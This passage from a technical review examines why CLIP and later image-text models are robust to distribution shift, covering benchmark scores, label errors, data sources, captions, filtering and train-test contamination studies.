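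A larger dataset did not always help, either. When the dataset grew from 400 million pairs to 2 billion, the two smallest models got no better, and sometimes got worse, if they saw only 3 or 13 billion samples during training. They benefited only at 34 billion samples. The source of the data also mattered. A model trained on 2 billion LAION pairs scored 75.2% on ImageNet, while OpenAI's model of the same design scored 75.5% with a fifth as many pairs.

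### Scores up to 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the best image encoders scored far higher than the original CLIP. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models from Meta and compares it with the strongest alternatives. All scores in the next table are zero-shot and, except for CLIP's, come from that comparison.

| Model | Year | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
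|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| BASIC | 2021 | 85.7 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 |
| CoCa | 2022 | 86.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 85.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 96.0 | – |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 2025 | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| Perception Encoder (largest) | 2025 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 |

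BASIC and the largest Perception Encoder are another nearly matched pair, differing by only 0.3 points on ImageNet. The Perception Encoder, the newer model, scores 5.9 points higher on ObjectNet and 7.0 points higher on ImageNet-A. Because the two models are so close on ImageNet, these are also gains in effective robustness. Their scores on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are almost the same. The Perception Encoder also uses images at twice the resolution, 448 pixels a side rather than 224, which may help with small or oddly placed objects. LiT-22B did nearly as well on ObjectNet at 224 pixels, but its image encoder is more than ten times as large as the Perception Encoder's.

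Broad pretraining doesn't raise every score equally, and two models pretrained on huge web collections can tie on ImageNet but differ widely on another test. SigLIP-B/16 was pretrained on captioned images from a collection of about 10 billion, 25 times the size of CLIP's, and has the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model, 76.2%. It matches or beats that model on ImageNet-R (90.2%) and ImageNet-Sketch (67.9%), and comes close on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A, however, it scores 45.1%, 32 points below CLIP. SigLIP-B/16 has a smaller encoder and a lower input resolution, and either could be the reason.

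Training technique also makes a difference. Bolya and colleagues held the data at 2.3 billion pairs, kept the training computation within a fixed budget, and changed one part of the recipe at a time. They tracked ImageNet accuracy and an average over six tests, including ImageNet. Doubling the batch size, and so the number of samples seen, added 0.6 points on ImageNet and 1.1 on the average. Finishing training on higher-resolution images added 0.5 and 1.4 points. Heavier cropping and changes of brightness added 2.4 points on ObjectNet, even though the model had already seen billions of samples. The researchers concluded that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while robustness can also grow with better training technique. Some of the larger gains on the average are probably what the higher ImageNet accuracy would predict, since accuracy on ImageNet-A rises quickly as models improve. Still,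 these results are hard to reconcile with the view that only the data matter.

A final round of training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest model's accuracy by 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and by about 1 point on ObjectNet. ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.2 points and ImageNetV2 accuracy did not rise, so nearly all of the small improvement on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet is effective robustness.

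High scores on ObjectNet also depend on limiting the answers to the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. When models have to choose among all 313 ObjectNet classes, the largest Perception Encoder's score falls from 88.2% to 79.0%, and the largest SigLIP 2's score falls from 88.0% to 78.1%.

Multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text and answer in words, are harder to score on these tests because they can give answers outside the list of classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 625 classes. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% when it had to name one of the listed classes exactly, and 62.0% when it could answer freely and a program matched its answer to the nearest class name. Under the best procedure for each, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 76.4% and the open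 model Qwen3-VL 68.7%, below the 84.1% of the largest SigLIP 2. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far from the strongest model of 2026. Since ImageNet is not a shifted test, these figures do not measure robustness.

### What label errors hide

At the highest accuracies, some of the remaining mistakes are due to flaws in the test. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation set with seven trained annotators, who could consult AI models' predictions. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, although the original set allows only one answer, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class. The new labels are also imperfect, because the annotators were not wildlife experts and the models' predictions may have influenced them.

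EVA-02, a model fine-tuned on ImageNet, scores 90% on the 625 classes that Kisel and colleagues examined, even though 12% of the test's labels are wrong. This is probably because its training labels contain the same kinds of mistake and it has learned to repeat some of them. Among pictures with a single correct label that differs from the original one, EVA-02 gave the correct label for 26.8% and GPT-4o for 38.3%. Correcting the labels left EVA-02's overall score almost unchanged at 90.0%, but raised the largest SigLIP 2 from 84.1% to 87.1% and GPT-4o from 76.4% to 82.4%. Part of the rise comes from a more lenient scoring rule, which accepts any valid label and counts every answer as right when a picture has none.

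This matters for effective robustness because the calculation starts from ImageNet accuracy. If the original labels understate the ID accuracy of zero-shot models more than that of ImageNet-trained ones, they make the zero-shot models look more robust than they are. On the invented line used earlier, with slope 1 and intercept −0.6, raising ID accuracy from 84.1% to 87.1% raises predicted OOD accuracy by 4.3 points. The model's effective robustness would fall by that amount unless corrected labels on the shifted test also raised its score there. They might, since Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet's problems also occur in the tests derived from it, and at a similar rate in ImageNetV2.

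An error of this size could not account for CLIP's lead of 35 or 40 points over ResNet-101, but it is larger than most of the differences between the 2022 and 2025 models. On ImageNetV2, the largest Perception Encoder scores 80.2% and BASIC scores 80.6%, which is not good evidence that either is more robust. Scores may have stayed near 80% as much because of the labels as because of the models.

### Early results on text

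Researchers studied pretraining and natural shift in text before CLIP appeared. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) compared older text models with pretrained transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT. The pretrained models lost less accuracy under shift, for example when classifying reviews as positive or negative after training on a different kind of review. Larger models were not always more robust. In 2021, Radford and colleagues counted the pretrained models' advantage as a gain in relative robustness. They also cited a 2020 study by Miller and others that found little evidence of effective robustness in question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and wondered whether zero-shot language models would do better.

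In *Exploring the Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on 16 datasets. In many cases in-distribution accuracy alone determined out-of-distribution accuracy, regardless of the model's design or size. The exceptions, as with CLIP, were models used zero-shot or with only a few examples in the prompt, which were more robust than models fully fine-tuned on one dataset. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the study covers changes in the source of the passages and questions, but not changes in the layout of a question or in its correct answer since training.

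## Why the gains came: broader data, not the training method

CLIP differed from the ImageNet models of its day in several ways at once, and any of them could have made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate them. Radford and colleagues had already found that the design and size of the network did not affect CLIP's effective robustness. That left five candidates:

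- the size of the training set, 400 million images
- the training distribution, meaning where the images came from and what they show
- language supervision, meaning that the model learned from captions
- the text prompts that turn CLIP into a classifier at test time
- the contrastive loss, the quantity that CLIP's training minimises

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution explains nearly all of the gain. They reached this conclusion largely by ruling out the other four possible causes, with stronger evidence against some than others.

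They ran no new experiment on size, relying instead on the finding of Taori, Miller and their colleagues that a larger sample from the same source moves a model along its line. Those experiments used datasets far smaller than CLIP's. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites some evidence at CLIP's scale from the developers of OpenCLIP, who observed that CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend in effective robustness as OpenAI's models, which had at least 27 times as many. The models trained on less data are much less accurate, but about as robust as expected for CLIP models with their accuracy.

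### The same images with captions and with labels

Isolating the effect of captions requires images that have both captions and class labels, so Fang and colleagues built such a dataset, ImageNet-Captions. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo site Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The researchers used these to retrieve the title, description and tags that each photographer had posted. After they removed offensive text and images outside the standard training set, 463,622 images remained, a little over a third of that set. The text includes the name of the image's class in 94% of cases, but it is ordinary Flickr text and may not otherwise describe the picture. For example, the text for one photograph of a rocking chair includes a remark that somebody's mother has left the building.

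They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and their text, and trained the same encoder as an ordinary classifier on the images and their labels. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and the label-trained model reached 48.7%. Because these accuracies are so far apart, it is fairer to compare the caption-trained model with label-trained models that saw only part of the images. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

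| Trained with | Share of images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels | 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

In the middle rows, the caption-trained model falls between the two label-trained models on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. It does worse than both on sketches and better than both on ObjectNet. Captions therefore gave no consistent advantage, and nothing like the lead of 35 or 40 points that OpenAI's CLIP has over ResNet-101 on sketches and ObjectNet.

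Fang and colleagues tested a version of the idea that captions help only when there are hundreds of millions of them. They started with the text encoder that OpenAI had already trained on its 400 million captions and added a new image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6%, or to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness did not improve. In another variant, they replaced each caption with a phrase such as "A photo of a payphone". Accuracy rose to 50.5%, close to that of the label-trained model, so the photographers' extra words had lowered accuracy on a dataset of this size. Effective robustness again did not improve.

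### Web photographs without a language model

In the second main experiment, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this data do show effective robustness, and the experiment tested whether a model without a text encoder could become as robust from the same photographs.

They began with a network pretrained on the images alone using SimCLR. SimCLR also uses a contrastive loss, but it matches two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture rather than a picture and its caption.

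Next, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names. If a caption contained exactly one class name, they gave the image that label. They discarded the other images. This left 1.69 million images, or 11.4% of the set, spread very unevenly over 953 classes. They fine-tuned the SimCLR network on these images as an ordinary classifier.

The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model with the same image encoder, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two have similar effective robustness, and both have more than models trained on ImageNet.

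This is the best evidence in the paper that the source of the images matters more than the language model. The experiment still uses some language, since the class names came from captions, and it still uses contrastive training in the SimCLR stage. When Fang and colleagues skipped that stage and trained on the 1.69 million labelled images from scratch, ImageNet accuracy was at most 5.7%, too low for a useful comparison.

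### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred ways of prompting a trained CLIP model, varying the phrases, the class names and the number of synonyms, and even surrounding the class name with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. The prompts did no better than mixing random guesses into CLIP's answers, which also narrows the gap between tests because random guessing scores equally badly on all of them.

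To test the role of the contrastive loss, Fang and colleagues examined models pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three image-only methods that they class as contrastive. All three had little or no effective robustness. So the loss cannot produce robustness from ImageNet's images, although it might still contribute when the images come from the web. A non-contrastive method, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, did somewhat better than these three, and Fang and colleagues could not explain why, but it was still much less robust than CLIP.

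Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, compared CLIP-style models with classifiers trained on web images from the same sources, using the standard classification loss and labels found by searching the captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style models when both were trained on LAION or on Conceptual Captions, another collection of captioned web images, but always less robust when both were trained on YFCC. Robustness therefore does not require contrastive training on captions, but the training method can matter, and its effect depends on the data. This fits poorly with the claim that the other factors contribute almost nothing.

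### Which web data, for which shift

If the training distribution is the main cause of the gains, anyone building a dataset needs to know which distribution to choose. Fang and colleagues had compared only two sources. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources and tested them on four shifts.

| Source | Where the pairs come from | Pairs | Shifts on which it stood out |
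|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million | – |
| LAION | Web pages, 2014–2021 | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Web pages | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 forums on Reddit | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | A seller of stock images | 15 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million | – |

All six sources produced the same line on ImageNetV2 but different lines on the other tests, and no source was best on all of those. The Wikipedia pairs show that careful editing did not guarantee robustness.

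Mixing two data sources gave less effective robustness on each shift than using the better source alone. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and these models fell between the YFCC line and the LAION line. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the mixture of 15 million. Models trained on a mixture could still be more accurate than models trained on either source alone if the mixture contained more data.

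Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a variant of the two-cloud model that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy on the line. The centres of the clouds lie at ±θ in the training data, at ±θ_ID in the ID test and at ±θ_OOD in the OOD test. Training on n examples in d dimensions produces a linear classifier whose weights equal θ plus random noise, and the noise shrinks as n grows. When n and d are both large, the accuracy on each test is

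acc = Φ( cos(θ_test, θ) · ρ_test · ρ · √(n/d) / ξ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ρ and ρ_test measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in the training and test data, and ξ depends on the training algorithm. Applying the probit to both accuracies and dividing one by the other gives the slope of the line:

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) / Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = ρ_OOD · cos(θ_OOD, θ) / ( ρ_ID · cos(θ_ID, θ) )

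In this model, the number of examples and the training algorithm cancel out, so robustness depends only on the two tests and the direction of the training data. A data source can therefore improve robustness only if its direction aligns more with the OOD test relative to the ID test.

Mixing two data sources gives clouds centred at the weighted average of the sources' centres, so the mixture's direction lies between theirs. In an invented example, the ID and OOD tests are equally noisy and their directions are 60° apart. Source A points in the same direction as the ID test, so its slope is cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5. Source B points halfway between the tests, 30° from each, so its slope is 1. An equal mixture points 15° from the ID test and 45° from the OOD test, so its slope is cos 45° / cos 15° ≈ 0.73. At an ID accuracy of 84%, OOD accuracy would be 69% for a model trained on A, 84% for one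 trained on B, and 77% for one trained on the mixture.

Averaging the outputs of two CLIP models, each trained on a different data source, gave results on the same line as training one model on both sources. Dataset builders can use this to estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on all the data combined.

These experiments used 5 to 15 million pairs per source, far fewer than commercial models use. Nguyen and colleagues expect the lines to hold at larger scale, since earlier work found that a 1% sample of a dataset gives the same line as the full dataset. Feuer and colleagues are more doubtful. In their comparison, extrapolating from low-accuracy to high-accuracy models could fail when the loss function changed, even on the same data.

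### Filtering

LAION is a dataset of image-text pairs collected from the web and filtered with a CLIP model from OpenAI. Pairs were removed if the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text was below 0.3. Medium-sized models trained on LAION were comparable to the original CLIP.

The model of Nguyen and colleagues suggests why this could work. If an existing classifier has a better slope than one trained on the raw data, and filtering is more likely to keep examples the more strongly they agree with that classifier, the average direction of the remaining data shifts towards it. A new model trained on the filtered data then also has a better slope than one trained on the raw data, though its slope can at best match that of the existing classifier. Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody had yet shown that CLIP is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered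 pool, as this explanation requires.

A much simpler filter can also have a large effect. When Feuer and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on 2 million random pairs from YFCC, it scored 11.9% on ImageNet and averaged 5.4% on the shifted tests. With 2.2 million pairs whose captions named an ImageNet class, the scores were 16.7% and 10.8%. Accuracy on the shifted tests doubled with almost no change in the amount of data, a larger gain than expected from the rise on ImageNet. The filter favours the classes being tested, so it may help less on other tasks.

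### The case for captions

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP and SimCLR under conditions as similar as they could make them, with the same images, image encoder and image distortions. They then froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its vectors for each of 12 other tasks, and averaged the accuracies. This average measures how useful the vectors are for new tasks, not effective robustness. Santurkar and colleagues call their work complementary to that of Fang and colleagues.

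On MS-COCO, a set of about 120,000 images for which paid annotators wrote five descriptions each, SimCLR averaged 56.0% and CLIP 57.5%. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when it trained on one of the five descriptions, picked at random each time. On YFCC, the result depended on the number of images. With 100,000, SimCLR averaged 55.5% and CLIP only 34.7%, but with 500,000, CLIP averaged 58.8% and SimCLR 55.4%. SimCLR improved little with more images, so extra images could not make up for the missing captions.

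Caption quality mattered a great deal. One MS-COCO image-caption pair was worth about five YFCC pairs, because people who post photos on Flickr seldom describe what the photos show. When Santurkar and colleagues had an AI model write new captions for the 100,000 YFCC images, CLIP's average rose from 34.7% to 54.8%. This weakens the inference from ImageNet-Captions, whose text also comes from Flickr and so may be a poor test of what captions can do.

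Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) dispute the conclusion of Fang and colleagues in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. They offer a proof, for simplified linear models, that learning from detailed captions can itself produce robustness.

In the first example, nearly all training pictures of cows show grass. Grass looks much the same everywhere, while cows vary, so grass is easier for a classifier trained on labels to learn. CLIP's loss also contrasts a picture of one cow with the captions for pictures of other cows. The grass does not help tell these cows apart, so the model has to learn how they differ.

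Let z_c describe the animal and z_g the background. Each averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and z_c has a spread of 1 while z_g has almost none. In the training data, the background nearly always matches the animal, and in the real world it matches half the time. Xue and colleagues show that the caption-trained model then classifies a picture by the sign of roughly

2·z_c + z_g

The weight on the animal is 1 plus the animal's variance, so variation helps. When the background misleads, the sum has a mean of 2 − 1 = 1 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 2, so the model is right in Φ(0.5) ≈ 69% of cases. When the background agrees, the model is right in Φ(1.5) ≈ 93% of cases. Its overall accuracy is about 81%, and no model could exceed 85%. A model trained on labels reaches at most 67% overall and at most 33% where the background misleads.

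If the captions include only "cow" and "grass", with no description of the individual cow, the weight on the animal falls from 2 to 1. The animal and background terms then cancel when the background is misleading, and accuracy on those images drops to 50%.

The second mechanism is that captions can provide information about one class in pictures of another. If every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. A CLIP-style model can learn that trees need not be green from a caption that mentions a bare tree behind a wolf, but not from the label "wolf" alone.

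The proof shows that captions could have this effect, but not that they caused CLIP's gains. The supporting experiments on real images are small. In the main one, Xue and colleagues trained a three-layer network on top of frozen encoders, using MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions. Caption-trained models had more effective robustness than label-trained ones, and replacing the captions with labels reduced this advantage. But the caption-trained models were less accurate on ID data, so the two kinds of model had similar OOD accuracy.

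Feuer and colleagues ran two further checks on 100 ImageNet classes. In the first, adding machine-written descriptions to the captions made no difference on an ImageNet-based training set, though it did help on a less carefully selected one. In the second, they deleted every caption word that was not part of a class name or prompt. Accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6% on ImageNet and from 21.7% to 17.7% on average across the shifted tests. The model had evidently learned something from the other words, as Xue and colleagues would predict. But both scores fell by about the same proportion, which suggests that the words mainly improved accuracy in general.

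*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence for the data explanation. The study combined images of the same 100 classes from ImageNet, LAION and two other sources, and trained a ResNet-50 on them with ordinary labels. With about 1.2 million images, the network scored 90.8% on the ordinary test and averaged 65.5% on four shifted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet, a dataset of about the same size, scored 95.6% and 50.5% on these classes. With 2.4 million images, the label-trained network was about as accurate and robust as OpenAI's CLIP with the same image encoder, which was trained on 400 million. The comparison favours the smaller dataset, because nearly all of its images were chosen for the classes in the test. Still, it shows that a model can achieve this kind of robustness on a narrow task without captions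 or hundreds of millions of examples.

Feuer and colleagues also object that architecture matters more than the data explanation implies. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the older VGG-16 averages 26.6% on the shifted tests and the newer VOLO-D5 averages 59.4%. The line would predict some of this gap, because VOLO-D5 is also 14 points more accurate on ImageNet itself and the average includes ImageNet-A, where scores rise steeply as models improve. Still, the gap and the gains that Bolya and colleagues obtained in 2025 by changing the training recipe on fixed data together suggest that the method has some effect of its own.

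### What "diversity" was shown to mean

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution. Their experiments show that changing the training distribution changes effective robustness. They did not measure diversity or vary it while holding everything else fixed.

The mixing experiments suggest that more varied data is not always better. Models trained on a mixture of YFCC and LAION were less robust than models trained on LAION alone on the shifts where LAION did well, even though the mixture came from a wider range of sources. Nguyen and colleagues recommend taking more data from the sources that do well on their own, rather than sampling at random from every available source for the sake of diversity.

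Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, separately varied the number of pretraining examples, the set of labels and their meaning, the diversity of the images, and the domains they came from. They then fine-tuned the models, mainly on camera-trap pictures, and measured effective robustness at new locations. The number of pretraining examples mattered most, and the other properties had little influence. For instance, using a quarter of the ImageNet classes with four times as many images in each made no difference.

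This result is compatible with the finding that size does not matter. Taori, Miller and their colleagues varied the amount of data from the source on which they also measured ID accuracy, while Ramanujan and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data from other sources. The Ramanujan result also concerns fine-tuned models on one main kind of shift, whereas Fang and colleagues were explaining how zero-shot CLIP performs on drawings, household objects and new photographs. Someone building a camera-trap system may therefore do best to pretrain on as many images as possible, while someone who wants a zero-shot model that recognises sketches should care more about where the images come from.

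According to Nguyen and colleagues' theory of zero-shot models, a data source helps on a shift when its images are closer to the shifted test images, and a broad collection helps on many shifts because it is likely to contain images close to each test set. Shutterstock sells drawings as well as photographs, which may be enough to explain its advantage on sketches.

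## Whether the tests were still unfamiliar to the models

A set of sketches tests how well a model handles an unfamiliar style only if the model was not already trained on many sketches. This was roughly true of ImageNet models, because ImageNet's annotators collected only photographs. CLIP was trained on data from the open web, which contains many drawings. Its developers at OpenAI raised this problem themselves and called it naive to assume that varied training data would make every test familiar.

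CLIP's developers gave handwritten digits as an example of how this can fail. CLIP reads computer-rendered text well, and such text is common on the web. But on the handwritten digits in MNIST, it was less accurate than logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers. When the developers searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no images that look like MNIST digits. The comparison with logistic regression is a little unfair, because that classifier trains on MNIST's labelled digits and zero-shot CLIP does not, but the contrast between typed and handwritten characters shows the same weakness without it.

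The developers also looked for copies of test images in the training data. Across 35 datasets, an average of 3.2% of the test images had a near-duplicate there. If p is this share, the copies raise the measured accuracy by

acc_all − acc_clean = p · (acc_copied − acc_clean)

Even if CLIP were 20 points more accurate on copied images, an overlap of 3.2% would add only 0.6 points to its overall accuracy. The largest gain the developers detected was also 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with an overlap of 12.1%. They could not confirm that their detector found every copy among 400 million images, but copies are a poor explanation for leads of 35 or 40 points. A test can also become familiar without copies. Thousands of teapot sketches in the training data will help a model recognize a test sketch of a teapot, even if that particular sketch is not among them.

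### Measuring against two familiar tests

Most studies of CLIP's effective robustness used ImageNet as the ID test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the ID test can reverse which models look more robust. It compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on Flickr photographs from YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet as the ID test, the YFCC models mostly had higher OOD accuracy than ImageNet models with the same ID accuracy. The result mostly reversed when the ID test was a set of held-out YFCC images whose captions matched ImageNet class names. Each group looked robust when the ID test came from the other group's data, because that test underestimated how good the group's models were.

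Shi and colleagues therefore used both ID tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the predicted OOD accuracy is

β(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)))

where the weights w_x and w_y and the constant b come from a least-squares fit. On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the actual OOD accuracy minus the prediction.

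In an invented example, both weights are 0.5 and b is 0. An ImageNet-trained model scores 75% on ImageNet and 50% on the web test, a web-trained model has the reverse scores, and both score 63% on the OOD test. The web-trained model would seem far more robust if compared on ImageNet alone, because it scores only 50% there. But the plane predicts about 63% for both models, so neither has any effective robustness.

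For the comparison with LAION, the researchers fitted the plane to 107 models. Of these, 37 were trained on ImageNet, 14 on 15 million LAION pairs, and 56 on mixtures of the two. The table shows how well each prediction method fits the models, and the LAION models' effective robustness under that method, in percentage points.

| Shifted test | R², ImageNet only | R², both ID tests | LAION models, ImageNet only | LAION models, both ID tests |
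|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | – | – | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The baseline here includes all 107 models, so the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of −5.05 points when ImageNet was the only ID test. The plane nearly eliminates the gap of about 11 points between the two groups. It also reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet models on new CIFAR-10-style images from 2.58 to 0.04 points, so the effect is not limited to CLIP.

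Adding a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used in fitting, so Shi and colleagues also evaluated existing OpenCLIP models that were not used in the fitting. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points with ImageNet as the only ID test to 1.30 with both ID tests. This is good evidence that the plane predicts well, although 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R.

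The meaning of the result is less settled. The researchers concluded that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. But their second ID test came from LAION, which contains many drawings, so a model that recognises drawings probably scores higher on that test. The plane then predicts a high score on sketches, so the model's skill with sketches no longer counts as robustness. On this reading, the result agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that the source of CLIP's training data explains its robustness.

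The method also requires a test set from each model's training distribution. Outsiders can't build one for CLIP, the model that started the debate, because OpenAI has not published CLIP's 400 million image-text training pairs. Shi and colleagues also assume that their two ID tests resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD tests, which is doubtful for LAION and ImageNet-Sketch. They say it is unclear whether such tests are still OOD for models trained on web data, and answering that question requires changing the models' training data.

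### Removing look-alikes

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) deleted the training images that most resembled the test images and trained CLIP again on the rest. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between two images' vectors in an existing CLIP model, a measure that reflects both content and style.

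Resemblance to the training data clearly affected accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in its training data, and up to about 69% of those that had a near-duplicate there. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set.

The researchers wanted the tests to be as unfamiliar to CLIP as they are to an ImageNet model. For every test image t, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set. They then deleted a LAION image x whenever

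s(t, x) > max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training images z

They started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing repeats, and added the ImageNet training images with simple captions so that the nearest ImageNet image was available to every model.

For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule deleted 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14% on the line for ImageNet models, so close look-alikes account for about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of advantage. For ImageNet-R, the rule deleted 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.48%. Applying the rule to six tests at once deleted 12.4 million images and lowered the two scores only slightly further, to 44.12% and 67.88%.

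For ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, few LAION images (under 280,000 for each test) were closer to a test image than ImageNet's own images were, and deleting them changed accuracy by at most 0.34 points. By this measure, LAION's images were not much more similar to ObjectNet's photos, with their odd viewpoints, than ImageNet's were. But the similarity scores come from a CLIP model, which may miss some kinds of resemblance that matter.

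Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested CLIP on a style absent from its training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, their rule deleted very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, chairs and other things. To test CLIP on an unseen style, they would have needed a way to find every drawing among hundreds of millions of images.

### Removing a whole style

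The same group built such a filter a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways training data can spoil a test. In *sample contamination*, the training data contain copies or near-copies of the test images. In *domain contamination*, they contain the kind of image that was meant to be unfamiliar, even if they contain none of the test images.

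One of the researchers sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. An image with fine, realistic texture counted as a photograph, and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm, for example, was ambiguous. The group then trained classifiers on these labels and kept an image only if a classifier's confidence passed a threshold at which it was right 98% of the time on a validation set. By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with 0.4% of the ImageNet training set. Looser thresholds raised the estimates to 13.9% and 1.2%.

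The filter also showed that the tests contained a mix of image types. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, the annotator found 22 photographs and 119 ambiguous images, so the researchers cleaned the tests as well as the training data.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the cleaned tests for CLIP models trained from scratch on four collections of about 57 million images each. Five of the tests use photographs and seven use renditions.

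| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none. Its accuracy on photographs did not fall, so the drop was not a general loss of accuracy. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch fell well below that of models trained on ordinary LAION data, towards the level of ImageNet models. It still recognised some drawings, and training on more photographs helped, but adding renditions helped far more per image.

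CLIP stayed robust after the 2023 deletion but not after the 2024 one because of differences in what remained in the training data. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their filter over the 2023 training set, they found that at least 6.4% of its images, more than 11 million, were renditions. CLIP had lost the closest look-alikes but could still learn what drawn objects look like from millions of other drawings. Together, the studies suggest that CLIP needs experience with a style, but not with near-copies of the test images.

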